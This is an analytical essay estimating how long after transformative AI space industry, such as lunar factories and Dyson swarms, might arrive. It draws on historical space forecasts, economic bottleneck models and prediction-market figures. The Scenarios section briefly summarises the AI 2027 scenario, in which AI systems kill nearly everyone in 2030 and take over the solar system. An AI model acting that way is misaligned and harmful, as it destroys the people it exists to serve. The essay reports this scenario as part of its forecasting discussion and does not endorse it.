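Planetary Resources announced in April 2012 that it would mine asteroids. Its backers included senior Google executives Larry Page and Eric Schmidt. The company planned to launch a small space telescope within two years to look for targets, and to have a fuel depot in space by 2020. It raised about $50 million and put two test satellites into Earth orbit, in 2015 and 2018. Then a funding round failed, and in October 2018 the blockchain company ConsenSys bought what was left.

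Deep Space Industries followed in January 2013, with much less money and even earlier target dates. It promised to send out prospecting spacecraft in 2015 and to start bringing back samples in 2016, but it never sent a spacecraft toward an asteroid. The company turned to thrusters for other people's satellites and found customers for them. Bradford Space took it over at the start of 2019.

Both companies needed funding for a decade or more before they could sell anything from an asteroid, and their investors did not wait that long. Their successors have started with cheaper missions. AstroForge, founded in 2022, has raised about $55 million and hopes to sell platinum-group metals on Earth. It launched a small refinery into Earth orbit in April 2023 but couldn't get it to work. In February 2025 it launched Odin, a probe meant to fly past an asteroid, and lost contact soon afterwards. The company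 then planned to launch a lander in 2026. Karman+ raised $20 million in February 2025 for a mission to collect material from a near-Earth asteroid, which it planned to launch in 2027.

Their progress so far resembles that of the earlier companies at the same age. AstroForge has sent a spacecraft beyond Earth orbit, which neither predecessor managed, but its second launch came 22 months after its first. If it keeps learning from its failures only once every two years, it will need a long time to build a working mine.

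### Apollo, Starlink and cheaper launches

Apollo met a deadline that looked just as unlikely. When President Kennedy proposed a Moon landing in May 1961, the United States had 15 minutes of experience with human spaceflight. Astronauts landed in July 1969, eight years and two months later.

At its peak, NASA received around 4% of federal spending, and about 400,000 people worked on Apollo. Even with that much labour, NASA needed 21 months to redesign the spacecraft and fly a crew again after a fire killed three astronauts in a ground test in January 1967. The pace did not last. NASA estimated that a full programme of follow-on missions would cost $450 million in 1967, but received $80 million. According to *After Skylab, 1973-1991*, the number of people working for NASA's contractors fell from 377,000 in the mid-1960s to 100,000 by October 1973.

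Starlink, SpaceX's network of internet satellites, is the best recent example of fast growth in space. Elon Musk said in January 2015 that a first version would be working in about five years, and SpaceX opened the service to test customers in October 2020. It launched its first batch of 60 satellites in May 2019, its 1,000th satellite in January 2021 and its 10,000th in October 2025. The total doubled about every 5 months up to the thousandth satellite and about every 17 months after that. At the early rate, it would have reached millions by late 2025.

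Internal SpaceX forecasts from 2015, which the *Wall Street Journal* published in 2017, projected that Starlink would have more than 40 million subscribers by 2025. It had about 9 million at the end of that year. Starlink also shows how fast factories on Earth can put mass into orbit, since everything in it comes from Earth. The Starlink satellites launched by October 2025 had a combined mass of about 5,000 tonnes, which would have to double 17 or 18 times to reach milestone B's billion tonnes.

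SpaceX has missed other dates badly. In 2017 Musk said he aimed to land two cargo Starships on Mars in 2022, a date he called aspirational. By late 2026 SpaceX had not sent a Starship beyond Earth orbit.

Launch prices fell from the Shuttle's $54,500 a kilogram to about $2,700 with the Falcon 9 in the 2010s, and to about $1,500 with the Falcon Heavy, which first flew in 2018. SpaceX has raised its list prices since then. If each kilogram delivered to L5 requires four in low orbit, today's price comes to about $6,000 a kilogram, plus the cost of the trip from low orbit to L5. That is close to the $7,000 that O'Neill assumed for the 1980s. Launch became about as cheap as his plan required, more than 30 years late, but no one has started on a colony, so launch prices can't have been the only obstacle.

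### What caused the delays

| Project | Forecast made | Promised date | Outcome by late 2026 | Main cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 1961 | Moon landing by the end of 1969 | Landed in July 1969 | No gap |
| O'Neill, first colony | 1974 | 1988 at the earliest | Never started | Funding, launch costs |
| O'Neill, power satellites | 1975 | All new US generating capacity by 1995 | None in service | Funding, weak demand |
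| Vajk and colleagues, lunar base | 1977 | March 1987 (hypothetical) | Never started | Funding, Shuttle flight rate |
| NASA team, lunar factory | 1980 | Laboratory work at once, no landing date | Only the first test roughly met | Funding, unsolved engineering |
| Planetary Resources | 2012 | Fuel depot by 2020 | Sold in 2018 | Funding, no early customers |
| Deep Space Industries | 2013 | First samples from 2016 | Sold in 2019 | Funding, no early customers |
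| Metzger and colleagues | 2013 | About 2033 if work began at once | No equipment landed | Funding, lack of large landers |
| Starlink | 2015 | Service in about five years | Test service in October 2020 | Less than a year late |
| Starship to Mars | 2017 | Cargo landing in 2022 | None sent | Test flights and redesign |

AI that made engineers and administrators almost free would have removed only some of these causes. The budget in *Building the Colony and Making It Prosper* allows a rough estimate of the saving. Before overheads, research and development account for 19% of the cost, and transport for 72%. If all the research, development and administration had cost nothing, the total would have fallen by about a third, to $129 billion, or a little more than three Apollos. This overstates the saving, because the development budget includes the first working model of each machine. The schedule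 begins with five years of research on Earth, so even instant research would have left about 17 years of testing, transport and construction.

Robots that could do physical work would have changed the plan much more. The colony was there to house the workers, so without them the project would not need the habitat or its ten-million-tonne shield, only about 32,000 tonnes of mines, launchers, power stations and processing plant. This is an inference from the group's list of masses, and the group assumed no more automation than industry already used in 1975. It suggests that O'Neill's costs and dates are a poor guide to a project without people.

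AI could also remove the cost of operations staff. A company like AstroForge could use AI to design its next probe in days and test far more of it in simulation, but it would still have to wait for a launch and a flight of several months to learn whether the probe worked. Starship has been delayed for a similar reason. SpaceX has had plenty of money and engineers, but it has found many of the rocket's faults only by flying it.

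Funding and demand are harder to judge. Congress rejected the power satellites when the country had cheaper ways to make electricity, and free engineering would have changed that only if it made the satellites cheaper than a coal plant. Even if AI made the economy rich enough to pay for them, people might still decide, as the Department of Energy did in 1980, that their options on Earth were adequate.

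### Limits of the evidence

Ten cases are too few for a reliable average delay, and five of them never really began. O'Neill's dates were the earliest he thought possible if work started soon, and the Ames schedule counts from an approval that never came. The cases that never began are good evidence that governments and investors often decline to pay for space industry, but they are almost no help in estimating how long it would take once somebody did pay. Only Apollo, Starlink, Starship and the mining companies are useful for that.

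The selection is also biased towards failure, because people remember the colonies that nobody built and forget forecasts that were too cautious. In February 1945 the writer Arthur C. Clarke suggested in a letter to *Wireless World* that satellites in fixed positions above the Earth might relay broadcasts in perhaps half a century. In a longer article later that year, he gave the relay stations living quarters for a crew. The first communications satellite in such an orbit was working in 1964, about 30 years earlier than he had suggested. Reliable electronics had made a crew unnecessary, so a small satellite that one rocket could launch was enough.

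None of the ten projects had skilled labour on the scale that transformative AI would bring. Apollo came closest, with 400,000 people, but they had to be paid, and most of them had left within a few years of the Moon landing.

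## Arguments that deployment takes decades or centuries

Some computer scientists and economists expect physical growth to stay slow even with AI that can do skilled work, because people would still have to test products, adopt them, and do the tasks machines cannot. They write about the economy on Earth, so applying their arguments to space is an inference.

### From invention to widespread use

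The best-known case for slow effects is *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity and the internet, which changed the world profoundly but gradually. They separate invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool.

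In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and later adaptation and lists what slows each stage. The last column of the table is an inference, since the slides do not mention space.

| Stage | Example from AI | What slows it | Equivalent for a lunar factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same approaches | A process for refining lunar soil |
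| Product | A code editor that uses AI | Making it reliable | A seed that runs without a repair crew |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps | Learning and safety | The first seed on the Moon |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Organisations, laws and norms | Many owners, launch licences, mining rules |

Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect AI progress to stall. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they wrote in September 2025 that AI's effects will be gradual even if its abilities keep improving rapidly. One of their examples is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though the failure to modernise is very costly. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told Mounk that he expects AI's effects to take decades, not months or years.

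Some of these obstacles would matter less on the Moon. Factory owners took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, largely because they had to rebuild factories designed around steam engines. A lunar factory would have no old layout to replace, and one company or government could build the first one without persuading millions of people to change how they work. Adaptation would matter more for a billion tonnes of equipment, which would need many launches and probably new rules on who may mine where.

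Narayanan's slides use self-driving cars as an example of a technology that took decades because it had to be improved through use. Reliability is a bigger problem in space, because a self-driving car that fails can stop and wait for a technician, while a factory on the Moon has to repair itself or wait for a delivery.

Binder replies that diffusion can delay an industrial explosion but not stop it. He expects AGI to spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or trains, since it could take over existing jobs. He also calls a few years of diffusion "a rounding error" next to the uncertainty over whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That comparison is useful for predicting a calendar date but not for estimating the wait after AGI, which is measured from AGI's arrival and includes every year of diffusion.

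The two sides disagree over whether diffusion takes a few years or several decades, but both could be right about the outcome. If diffusion took 30 years and a 1,000-tonne seed then doubled every year, space industry would reach milestone B, a billion tonnes of equipment, 50 years after AGI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also count their "decades" from a different event than the fastest estimates do. They think superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, and they argue that AI improving its own design would not remove external obstacles. But they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. In July, Narayanan (2026) restated in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. So "decades" is their forecast for a world without superintelligence,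 and it does not directly contradict a forecast of two years after superintelligence. They also decline to describe 2035 or 2045, so they give no date for anything in space.

### When the slowest task limits the rest

Economists usually start with how tasks depend on each other. Suppose a team needs ten days to make each new machine, five to design it and five to test it in a vacuum chamber. If AI makes the design work ten times faster, each machine takes 5.5 days and output rises by 82%. Even if design takes no time, output only doubles, because each machine still needs five days of testing.

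The economist Charles Jones calls the slow tasks "weak links". Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as computers had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. He thinks AI may well speed up growth, but only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) agrees that AI's effect on growth will be modest in the medium term.

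Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a draft from March whose numbers they call preliminary, give a formula for what happens when machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes:

output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of the economy's costs that goes to those tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If σ is zero, the tasks have to stay in fixed proportions. If σ is one or more, unlimited amounts of a single task would make total output unlimited. The example of the team with the vacuum chamber has s = ½ and σ = ½, which gives a doubling.

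| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1% more output | 2% more | 6% more |
| Cognitive work (a third) | 19% more | 50% more | 3.4 times as much |
| Everything but the last 5% | 3.6 times as much | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. The last row shows how much the results depend on that choice, and the right value for a lunar factory is not obvious. In the first year it would be close to zero, because an excavator can't dig without bearings, however much steel the refinery makes. Over a decade it would be higher, because engineers could design an excavator that needs fewer bearings.

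To estimate how growth changes over time, Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which machines gradually take over more tasks, including research. In their slower case, machines improve relative to workers at the rate they have in American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be on the old trend. In the faster case, all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry have. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. (Infinite income is where the equations break down, not a prediction.)

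One input is weak because it comes from asking ChatGPT which tasks industries had automated in each period, a step Jones and Tonetti call their "heroic measurement". If ChatGPT's answers overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the minimum lead Jones and Tonetti calculate for machines over workers would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

AI could also automate tasks faster than computers ever have. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones allows, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The 13% figure comes from another version of Jones's paper. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In *Why Economists and AI optimists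 talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks the two groups disagree largely because economists treat bottlenecks as serious constraints.

The dates in the simulations don't directly measure the wait after AGI, because AGI doesn't arrive in a single year in them. Machines take over tasks one after another, and growth becomes explosive only when the last weak links are gone. Most of the four decades in the faster case therefore pass before full automation, which is roughly where the economic models of robot factories begin. Those decades don't belong in an estimate that counts from full automation, though some of them do if the count starts from an earlier, weaker form of transformative AI.

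Which tasks remain for people also matters. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may do for several more decades are caring for a patient with dementia, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten, negotiating a business deal and playing professional sport. Only the rewiring resembles anything a lunar factory needs. Binder likewise argues that the growth of physical production on Earth does not depend on whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters. Shortages of such services could hold down GDP while the output of steel and robots doubled every year.

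A bottleneck in physical work would be more serious. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) presents a model in which people stay necessary because some essential physical tasks resist automation. With unlimited computing power, this result holds only if at least one essential task is infinitely expensive to automate. The paper assumes that such tasks exist, so it is not evidence that they do. Binder offers evidence against this assumption. Remotely operated machines have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s and have since built structures under the sea and performed surgery. The hardware for much skilled work exists, but it has lacked a competent controller that costs less than a person.

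### Who does the last task in 20

In reply to the bottleneck argument, Binder says production could still grow 20-fold if people had to do one task in 20. This assumes that freed workers move to that task. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only a 3.6-fold rise at σ = 0.3 because it holds the number of people doing the remaining tasks fixed. If everyone moved to those tasks and did them equally well, output would rise by another factor of 20, to about 72 times the original level. At σ = 0, the 3.6-fold factor falls to 1, leaving Binder's 20-fold rise.

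Most of the gain comes from people changing jobs. Even 72-fold growth is only about six doublings, and a 1,000-tonne seed needs 20 to reach a billion tonnes. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that such a one-off rise could still count as explosive if it happened within a few years. A rise like this on Earth could pay for a very large space programme, but it would not provide any workers on the Moon.

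People on Earth could do some of the missing work by remote control. In the larger case that Metzger and colleagues modelled, a lunar industry of 40,000 tonnes has up to 100,000 robots. If each robot needed a human operator for a twentieth of its work, 5,000 operators would have to be on duty at any moment, which would take a staff of about 21,000 working 40-hour weeks. An industry of a billion tonnes with the same proportions would need about 525 million operators, roughly a seventh of the world's workers. Automation on Earth would have freed many more people than that, so for remote work on the Moon, Binder's reply could hold almost until milestone B.

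It fails further away, because a signal takes about 9 to 25 minutes to reach Mercury and return. People on Earth could send instructions to robots there but could not control their movements in real time. A swarm that captured a tenth of the Sun's light would also have billions of times the mass of milestone B, so no human workforce could supervise a fixed share of the work.

Remote operators also help only when the robot lacks judgement. An operator on Earth works through the same cameras and grippers that the AI would use, so if the grippers cannot free a jammed bearing, neither can the operator. The factory would then need an astronaut or a replacement part from Earth. If such parts made up 5% of the factory's mass, shipments from Earth would limit its growth, as they do for any factory with 95% closure.

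Binder adds that people will probably have worked out how to automate the last tasks by the time the machine economy has grown 20-fold. This reply applies to space better than the first one. If robots on Earth learn the remaining tasks before anyone lands a seed, the bottleneck delays the landing but does not slow later growth. But some tasks may exist only on the Moon, such as clearing its abrasive dust out of a refinery, and practice on Earth would only partly prepare robots for them.

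### How hard the technology is to develop

Even if machines could do every task, the technology for new kinds of production would still have to be invented. Epoch AI argues that people who debate the future of AI have thought hard about how capable it might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. A nuclear weapon, for example, is much harder to develop than an axe, whoever does the work. Epoch AI finds it plausible that automating AI research would quickly produce AI far better than human experts, but doubts that a shortage of experts is the main obstacle to nanotechnology or Dyson swarms.

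Nobody has applied Epoch AI's three-step procedure to a self-expanding lunar factory, but the result might look like this:

1. **Define the technology.** A 1,000-tonne seed near a lunar pole makes its own mass in new equipment within two years, with at least 95% of that mass from local material. The new equipment then does the same.
2. **State the assumptions.** A million AI engineers, each as good as a leading human expert, think 100 times as fast as people. They control 10,000 robots on Earth, a set of large vacuum chambers and one heavy rocket a month.
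3. **Estimate the time.** The forecaster lists every machine in the seed, the tests each one needs, and which tests have to wait for the results of others.

The numbers in the first two steps are arbitrary, and a forecaster should vary them to find out which ones change the answer. The third step is most of the work. As a rough approximation:

delay = thinking time ÷ speed of the AI + rounds of testing × length of each round

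Once AI thinks fast enough, the delay depends mainly on how many experiments it needs. Suppose human engineers would need 12 years of thinking and six 18-month rounds of testing, or 21 years in total. AI that thought 100 times as fast would cut the delay to 9.1 years, and AI that thought 1,000 times as fast would save only about six more weeks. At either speed, cutting the rounds from six to two would reduce the delay to about three years.

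Some of those experiments have a minimum length. Showing that a factory can copy itself in two years takes two years, and showing that the copy works equally well takes another two. Engineers can find many faults sooner by testing single machines, running them harder than normal or trying dozens of designs at once. These methods help less with faults that build up slowly, such as impurities in metal that the factory keeps recycling, or with faults that stay hidden until engineers fix earlier ones.

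Other faults appear only when many machines work together. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes how Waymo's self-driving cars crowded into a parking lot and began honking at one another in the middle of the night. A good simulation might have predicted this, but only if someone had thought to include the parking lot. A factory with thousands of robots would create many more chances for such interactions.

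In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra summarises two reasons why real-world testing slows AI down: developers have to wait for data, and people may not want to be test subjects while the system still has faults. The second reason hardly applies on the Moon, where a runaway excavator would endanger nobody. Dasey's *AI Acceleration Has Natural Speed Bumps* gives clinical trials as an example of tests that AI cannot speed up, because they have to wait for patients and for the disease to progress. Tests of a lunar factory don't need patients, so they could be quicker and riskier than those for a new drug.

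One objection to the procedure is that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Epoch AI answers that forecasters can start by asking what a billion AIs only as good as top human experts could do. If these AIs could develop a technology within a few years, smarter ones could too. Otherwise, forecasters learn which extra abilities the faster estimates depend on.

The delay will not always be long. In his study of energy production after AGI, Binder designs a minimal solar power system that could double within weeks if robot labour were abundant, much faster than his doubling time of about a year for the whole economy. However, the system is on Earth and is far simpler than a factory that makes all its own parts.

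### Estimates of a century or more

Few people who expect slow deployment put a number on space industry. The long figures that do exist measure quite different things.

| Source | Counted from | Endpoint | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI without a discontinuity | Transformed economy on Earth | Decades |
| Jones and Tonetti, faster case | 2020 | Runaway growth on Earth | Under 40 years |
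| *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* | Start of 3.5% annual growth | One-eighth of the solar system's resources in use | 400 years |
| Freitas, interstellar probe | Landing of a 443-tonne seed | One new probe | 1,000 years |

Only the last two reach a century, and neither is about the wait after transformative AI or ends at milestone B.

A forecaster could also conclude that milestone B is centuries away by applying an ordinary growth rate to the 1,000-tonne seed. At 2.5% a year, the rate that Jones and Tonetti's slower case reaches in 2075, 20 doublings would take about 560 years. At the 9% a year that the World Economic Forum and McKinsey expect for the space economy, they would take about 160 years.

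But a new industry does not have to grow at the same rate as the economy around it. Sending 1% of current steel output into space would put nearly 20 million tonnes there each year and a billion tonnes in a little over 50 years, even with no economic growth on Earth and no factories on the Moon. This would take more than 300 Starship flights a day, and nobody has a reason to pay for them. So an estimate of several centuries is mainly a forecast that people will not want much industry in space, or that launches will stay expensive.

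Transformative AI makes that forecast harder to defend, because by definition it changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. People could still decide not to industrialize space. Binder doubts that a ban on automated industry would last on Earth, because such industry could grow almost anywhere and any country that allowed it would soon be much richer. A ban in space would be easier to enforce at first, since few countries can launch heavy rockets and other governments can see the launches. But it would have to last for centuries while robots made rockets cheaper and more countries learned to build them.

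## Forecasting platforms, expert judgements and scenarios

Some people estimate the wait by judgement, without designing a factory or modelling an economy. Forecasters enter probabilities on public websites, researchers describe what they expect to happen and in what order, and scenario writers describe one possible future year by year. Judgement can allow for things the models leave out, such as politics and accidents. But most of these people do not show how they arrived at their numbers, so their assumptions are hard to check.

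### Forecasts for five years after AGI

The most useful forecasts come from Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), an experimental set of 33 questions that the forecasting site opened in July 2024. Unless a question specifies otherwise, forecasters must assume that AGI has not caused human extinction.

In December 2024, the forecast on will_aldred's Metaculus question about whether a Dyson swarm will be under construction was 1%, with a range of 0.1% to 10%, and 37 people had answered. By November 2025, nine more people had answered and the forecast had fallen to 0.3%. Metaculus doesn't accept answers below 0.1%, so a forecaster who thinks the chance is one in a million has to enter the same number as one who thinks it is one in a thousand.

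The forecast also covers only the first five years. If it is right, nobody is likely to start a swarm within that time, but the wait could still be ten years or a thousand.

The forecasts depend heavily on what counts as starting a swarm. SpaceX now has permission to launch up to a million solar-powered data centres into Earth orbit, and someone could call these the start of a swarm because they would circle the Sun along with the Earth. The forecasters answered before SpaceX applied for that permission, and they either had something much larger in mind or did not expect anyone to try.

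The starting event is also less strict than it looks. Metaculus has two main questions about when AGI will arrive, and in late October 2026 the median forecasts were September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for the first general one. The stricter question requires a single system that can, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test and assemble a model car. A company could demonstrate such a system years before AI can do most human work at a competitive cost, which is where Binder's estimates begin. Five years after the demonstration might then be only two or three years after AI became cheap enough to run factories.

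Forecasters have also answered related questions about the same moment, five years after AGI:

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a Dyson swarm under construction? | 0.3% | 46 | November 2025 |
| Has another spacecraft overtaken Voyager 1 as the farthest from Earth? | 0.8% | 40 | November 2025 |
| Does fusion supply more than 10% of the world's energy? | 20% | 66 | November 2025 |
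| How much energy do people use in a year? | 422,000 TWh (243,000 to 967,000) | 28 | November 2025 |
| Has anyone uploaded a human mind? | 4.5% | 85 | October 2026 |
| How fast is world GDP growing? | 7.4% a year (3.4% to 11.6%) | 35 | October 2026 |

The median forecast in Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity’s energy consumption?* (2024) is roughly two and a half times current consumption. Binder's model, one of the main models of an industrial explosion, gives a similar increase for electricity, about 2.8 times after five years.

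Very few forecasters expect growth to go much further than that within five years. In February 2025, when 19 people had answered the energy question, Metaculus showed a 0.4% chance of energy use above 100 million terawatt-hours a year. That is around 600 times today's use and about 7% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, roughly the scale at which an economy might start to run out of room on Earth. The forecast chance of a Dyson swarm is almost the same, so the two forecasts are consistent.

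The fusion forecast is harder to reconcile with the one for the swarm. A tenth of the median forecast for energy use is 42,000 terawatt-hours a year, more than all the electricity the world now generates. Forecasters gave a one-in-five chance that people would build a fusion industry of that size, from nothing, within five years. They may think a swarm is far more difficult, or that nobody will want one while there are customers to supply on Earth. They may also have answered each question without thinking about the other.

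The Voyager question tests one of the fastest estimates. To overtake Voyager 1 within five years, a spacecraft launched on the day AGI arrived would have to average about 200 kilometres a second, more than ten times Voyager's speed. A craft travelling at nearly the speed of light would need little more than a day. Cotra, whom Epoch AI quotes, expects such craft within a year or two. If she is right and somebody launches one in time, the answer will be yes, but forecasters put the chance at 0.8%. (She counts from the arrival of superhuman AI, which could itself take up some of the five years.)

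World GDP would double in about ten years at 7.4% annual growth, and in a little over six at 11.6%. Both are far slower than the yearly doubling that Binder calculates for a fully automated economy. But he expects the first doubling of total production to take several years, so a forecast for year five may cover only the slow start of an industrial explosion.

Metaculus medians from separate questions cannot be reliably combined into a longer timeline. Metaculus forecasters expect the first superintelligent AI 28 months after the first weakly general AI, with a range of 8 to 117 months. Adding 28 months to September 2027, their expected date for weakly general AI, puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before they expect the first general AI system. Different people answer each question, and medians do not generally add up even when the same people answer every question.

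Forecasters do better when they can check their answers soon. In a survey that Epoch AI reviewed, participants predicted how well AI would do on several tests by the end of 2025. Their median forecast for open-ended machine learning problems was 1.1, and the best score was 1.13. For programming problems they predicted 88%, and the result was 80.9%. Most people who forecast the Dyson swarm won't learn whether they were right until at least the 2030s, and they gain little by spending days studying the engineering. If AGI arrives on the median date, its fifth anniversary will fall less than eight weeks before the question closes on 1 January 2036. If AGI arrives later than that, Metaculus will probably have to extend the deadline.

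### Bets on a calendar date

On Manifold, people bet play money on a series of questions about whether there will be a Dyson sphere around the Sun before a given year. In April 2025, the page for *Will there be a Dyson Sphere around the Sun before 2110?* showed a 4% chance before 2040, 9% before 2050, 13% before 2060, 17% before 2100 and 22% before 2110.

Taken literally, these prices imply that a sphere is more likely to appear between 2100 and 2110 than in the previous four decades combined, which nobody has good reason to believe. A trader would have to tie up play money for decades to profit from the mistake, so errors like this can last.

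Traders on a similar question gave a 25% chance that a structure capturing at least 1% of the Sun's output would be built before 2100, a 16% chance that it would be built in the following century, and a 59% chance that it would not be built before 2200. The 59% includes the possibilities that AGI does not arrive, that people do not survive it, and that nobody wants that much energy.

The wait is easier to estimate from the remaining 41% of futures, in which somebody builds the structure. The median date in those futures is in the late 2080s, nearly 60 years after Metaculus's median date for general AI. This gap is a rough inference that combines forecasts from two groups on two sites.

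Forecasts of calendar dates also change when people revise their AI timelines. The Metaculus median for general AI was about 2033 in February 2026, and it moved more than two years earlier by October. A trader who consistently expected a 30-year wait after AGI would have moved the date of the sphere by the same amount, without learning anything new about space.

### Researchers who give an order of events

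In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect industry in the solar system to come before journeys to other stars. Cheaper launches and better robots make it profitable to collect resources in space. Like Davidson, they think whoever collects them first could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Once that industry exists, they think widespread settlement of other star systems could follow "soon afterwards". They do not give a number of years for either step.

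They think AI will probably match the combined research effort of all human scientists within two decades, and possibly much sooner, and that it is more likely than not to produce at least a century's worth of progress in the ten years after that. They calculate that this much progress would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold in a decade, and they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their conservative case, research effort grows ten-million-fold.

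One blogger went further than this argument supports in concluding that anyone who thought people might develop space this century should now think it might happen within two decades. MacAskill and Moorhouse are estimating the average pace of research, and they expect less of a speed-up in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. Work on a lunar factory would probably speed up less for this reason, because it needs rounds of testing. They also expect nanotechnology to come late in the period of rapid progress, so their argument gives little support to estimates that molecular manufacturing will arrive within weeks of superintelligence.

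They want governments to agree on rules for resources in space before any of this happens. The rules might take effect once rapid AI progress has begun, or once the space economy is 1% the size of Earth's. The space economy could reach that size long before any factory operates in space. The World Economic Forum and McKinsey's total for the space economy in 2023 was already about 0.6% of the world economy, and nearly all of it came from satellites and their users.

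*Space governance*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a slow and a fast way for people to spread into space. In the slow one, people gradually found self-sustaining settlements over a century or longer. In the fast one, small probes build settlements from stored instructions and make more probes, and a short burst of launches could claim most of the places that people will ever settle. The guide does not measure either from the arrival of AI. The century is a poor estimate for industry run by robots because it applies to settlements of people, who need air, food and shielding.

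A second guide, 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, covers AI and industry on Earth but not space. It contrasts two views of what follows if AI keeps improving. One group, whose members tend to come from mathematics, philosophy, physics or computer science, expects AI to speed up its own research for 3 to 12 months, after which industry grows faster and faster. The other group, who tend to be economists, expects AI, technology and industry to accelerate together over 5 to 20 years. This disagreement probably explains some of the spread in estimates for space, because forecasters who disagree about the first decade on Earth will also disagree about how many robots and rockets exist at the end of it.

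80,000 Hours also repeats a calculation from Forethought that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion robots about as efficient as the human body. If each had the mass of a person, together they would weigh around 7 trillion tonnes, thousands of times the billion tonnes of equipment in milestone B. An economy near that size could reach milestone B by launching a tiny share of its machinery.

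### Scenarios

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027, and superintelligence arrives around the end of that year. The story then splits into two endings, and both reach space quickly.

In one ending, the United States and China race each other, and robots build factories in special economic zones. The AI systems kill nearly everyone in 2030 and spread their robots through the solar system. By 2035 they have turned trillions of tons of planetary material into rings of satellites around the Sun. In the other ending, the leading company slows down and in 2028 builds a superintelligence it can control. Rockets start launching in 2030, and people begin to settle the solar system.

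The first ending passes milestone B within about seven years of superintelligence, and by 2035 its satellites weigh thousands of times as much. If the robots started in 2030 with a 1,000-tonne seed, their equipment would have to double about every two months. A larger seed would allow slower growth, and by then Earth's factories could probably supply one. Another 20 doublings or so would take the satellites to milestone C, collectors that catch a large share of the Sun's light. At the same pace, that would take a little over three years. (These calculations are inferences, since the scenario gives only the outcome.)

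Metaculus's Dyson swarm question excludes this ending, because forecasters have to assume that humanity survives. They might give a swarm a higher probability without that condition. On a separate question, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of human extinction within five years of AGI at 1%, more than three times the chance they give to a swarm.

A scenario shows that a sequence of events is consistent and forces its writers to say what has to happen first, but its dates are weaker evidence. When *AI 2027* appeared, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and most of his co-authors expected it later. They wrote that the scenario was much better grounded up to 2026 than after it. The last date in a scenario is usually the least reliable, because each step adds room for delay. If a scenario has five steps and each has a 70% chance of happening on time, the chance that all five do is only 17%.

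Other scenarios place space development later. In *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, superintelligence itself probably does not arrive until the 2040s. Another scenario ends in 2040. In an online discussion of it, a reader speculated that serious robotic work would then start on the Moon before Mars, reasoning that the Moon is closer and has more useful minerals. The scenario's author had a vague impression that the Moon was short of important elements. Their disagreement is about closure, but neither worked out which elements a robot economy would need to import.

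### Claims by company leaders

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave what sounds like one of the earliest dates. In a 2025 interview with *Wired*, he described an era in which AGI cures diseases and finds new sources of energy, and people "travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy". According to NDTV, he added, "I think that will begin to happen in 2030."

Headlines simplified Hassabis's claim. Burleigh (2025), in *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years*, reported it as a prediction that people will colonise the galaxy in 2030. But Hassabis had introduced the era of abundance with "If everything goes well" and the part about the stars with "If that all happens". He also said only that it would begin in 2030, and he may have meant the whole era, not the first departure for another star.

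Wilkins, in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us “Colonize the Galaxy”*, objects that even a ship travelling at the speed of light could not reach the nearest star by 2030, because the star is more than four light-years away. This is correct, but Hassabis did not claim that a ship would reach a star by then. His own forecast for AI supports a better objection. Wilkins reports that Hassabis gave a 50% chance of AGI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. For colonisation to begin in 2030, AGI would have to arrive at the very start of that range, which would leave almost no time to design and build anything.

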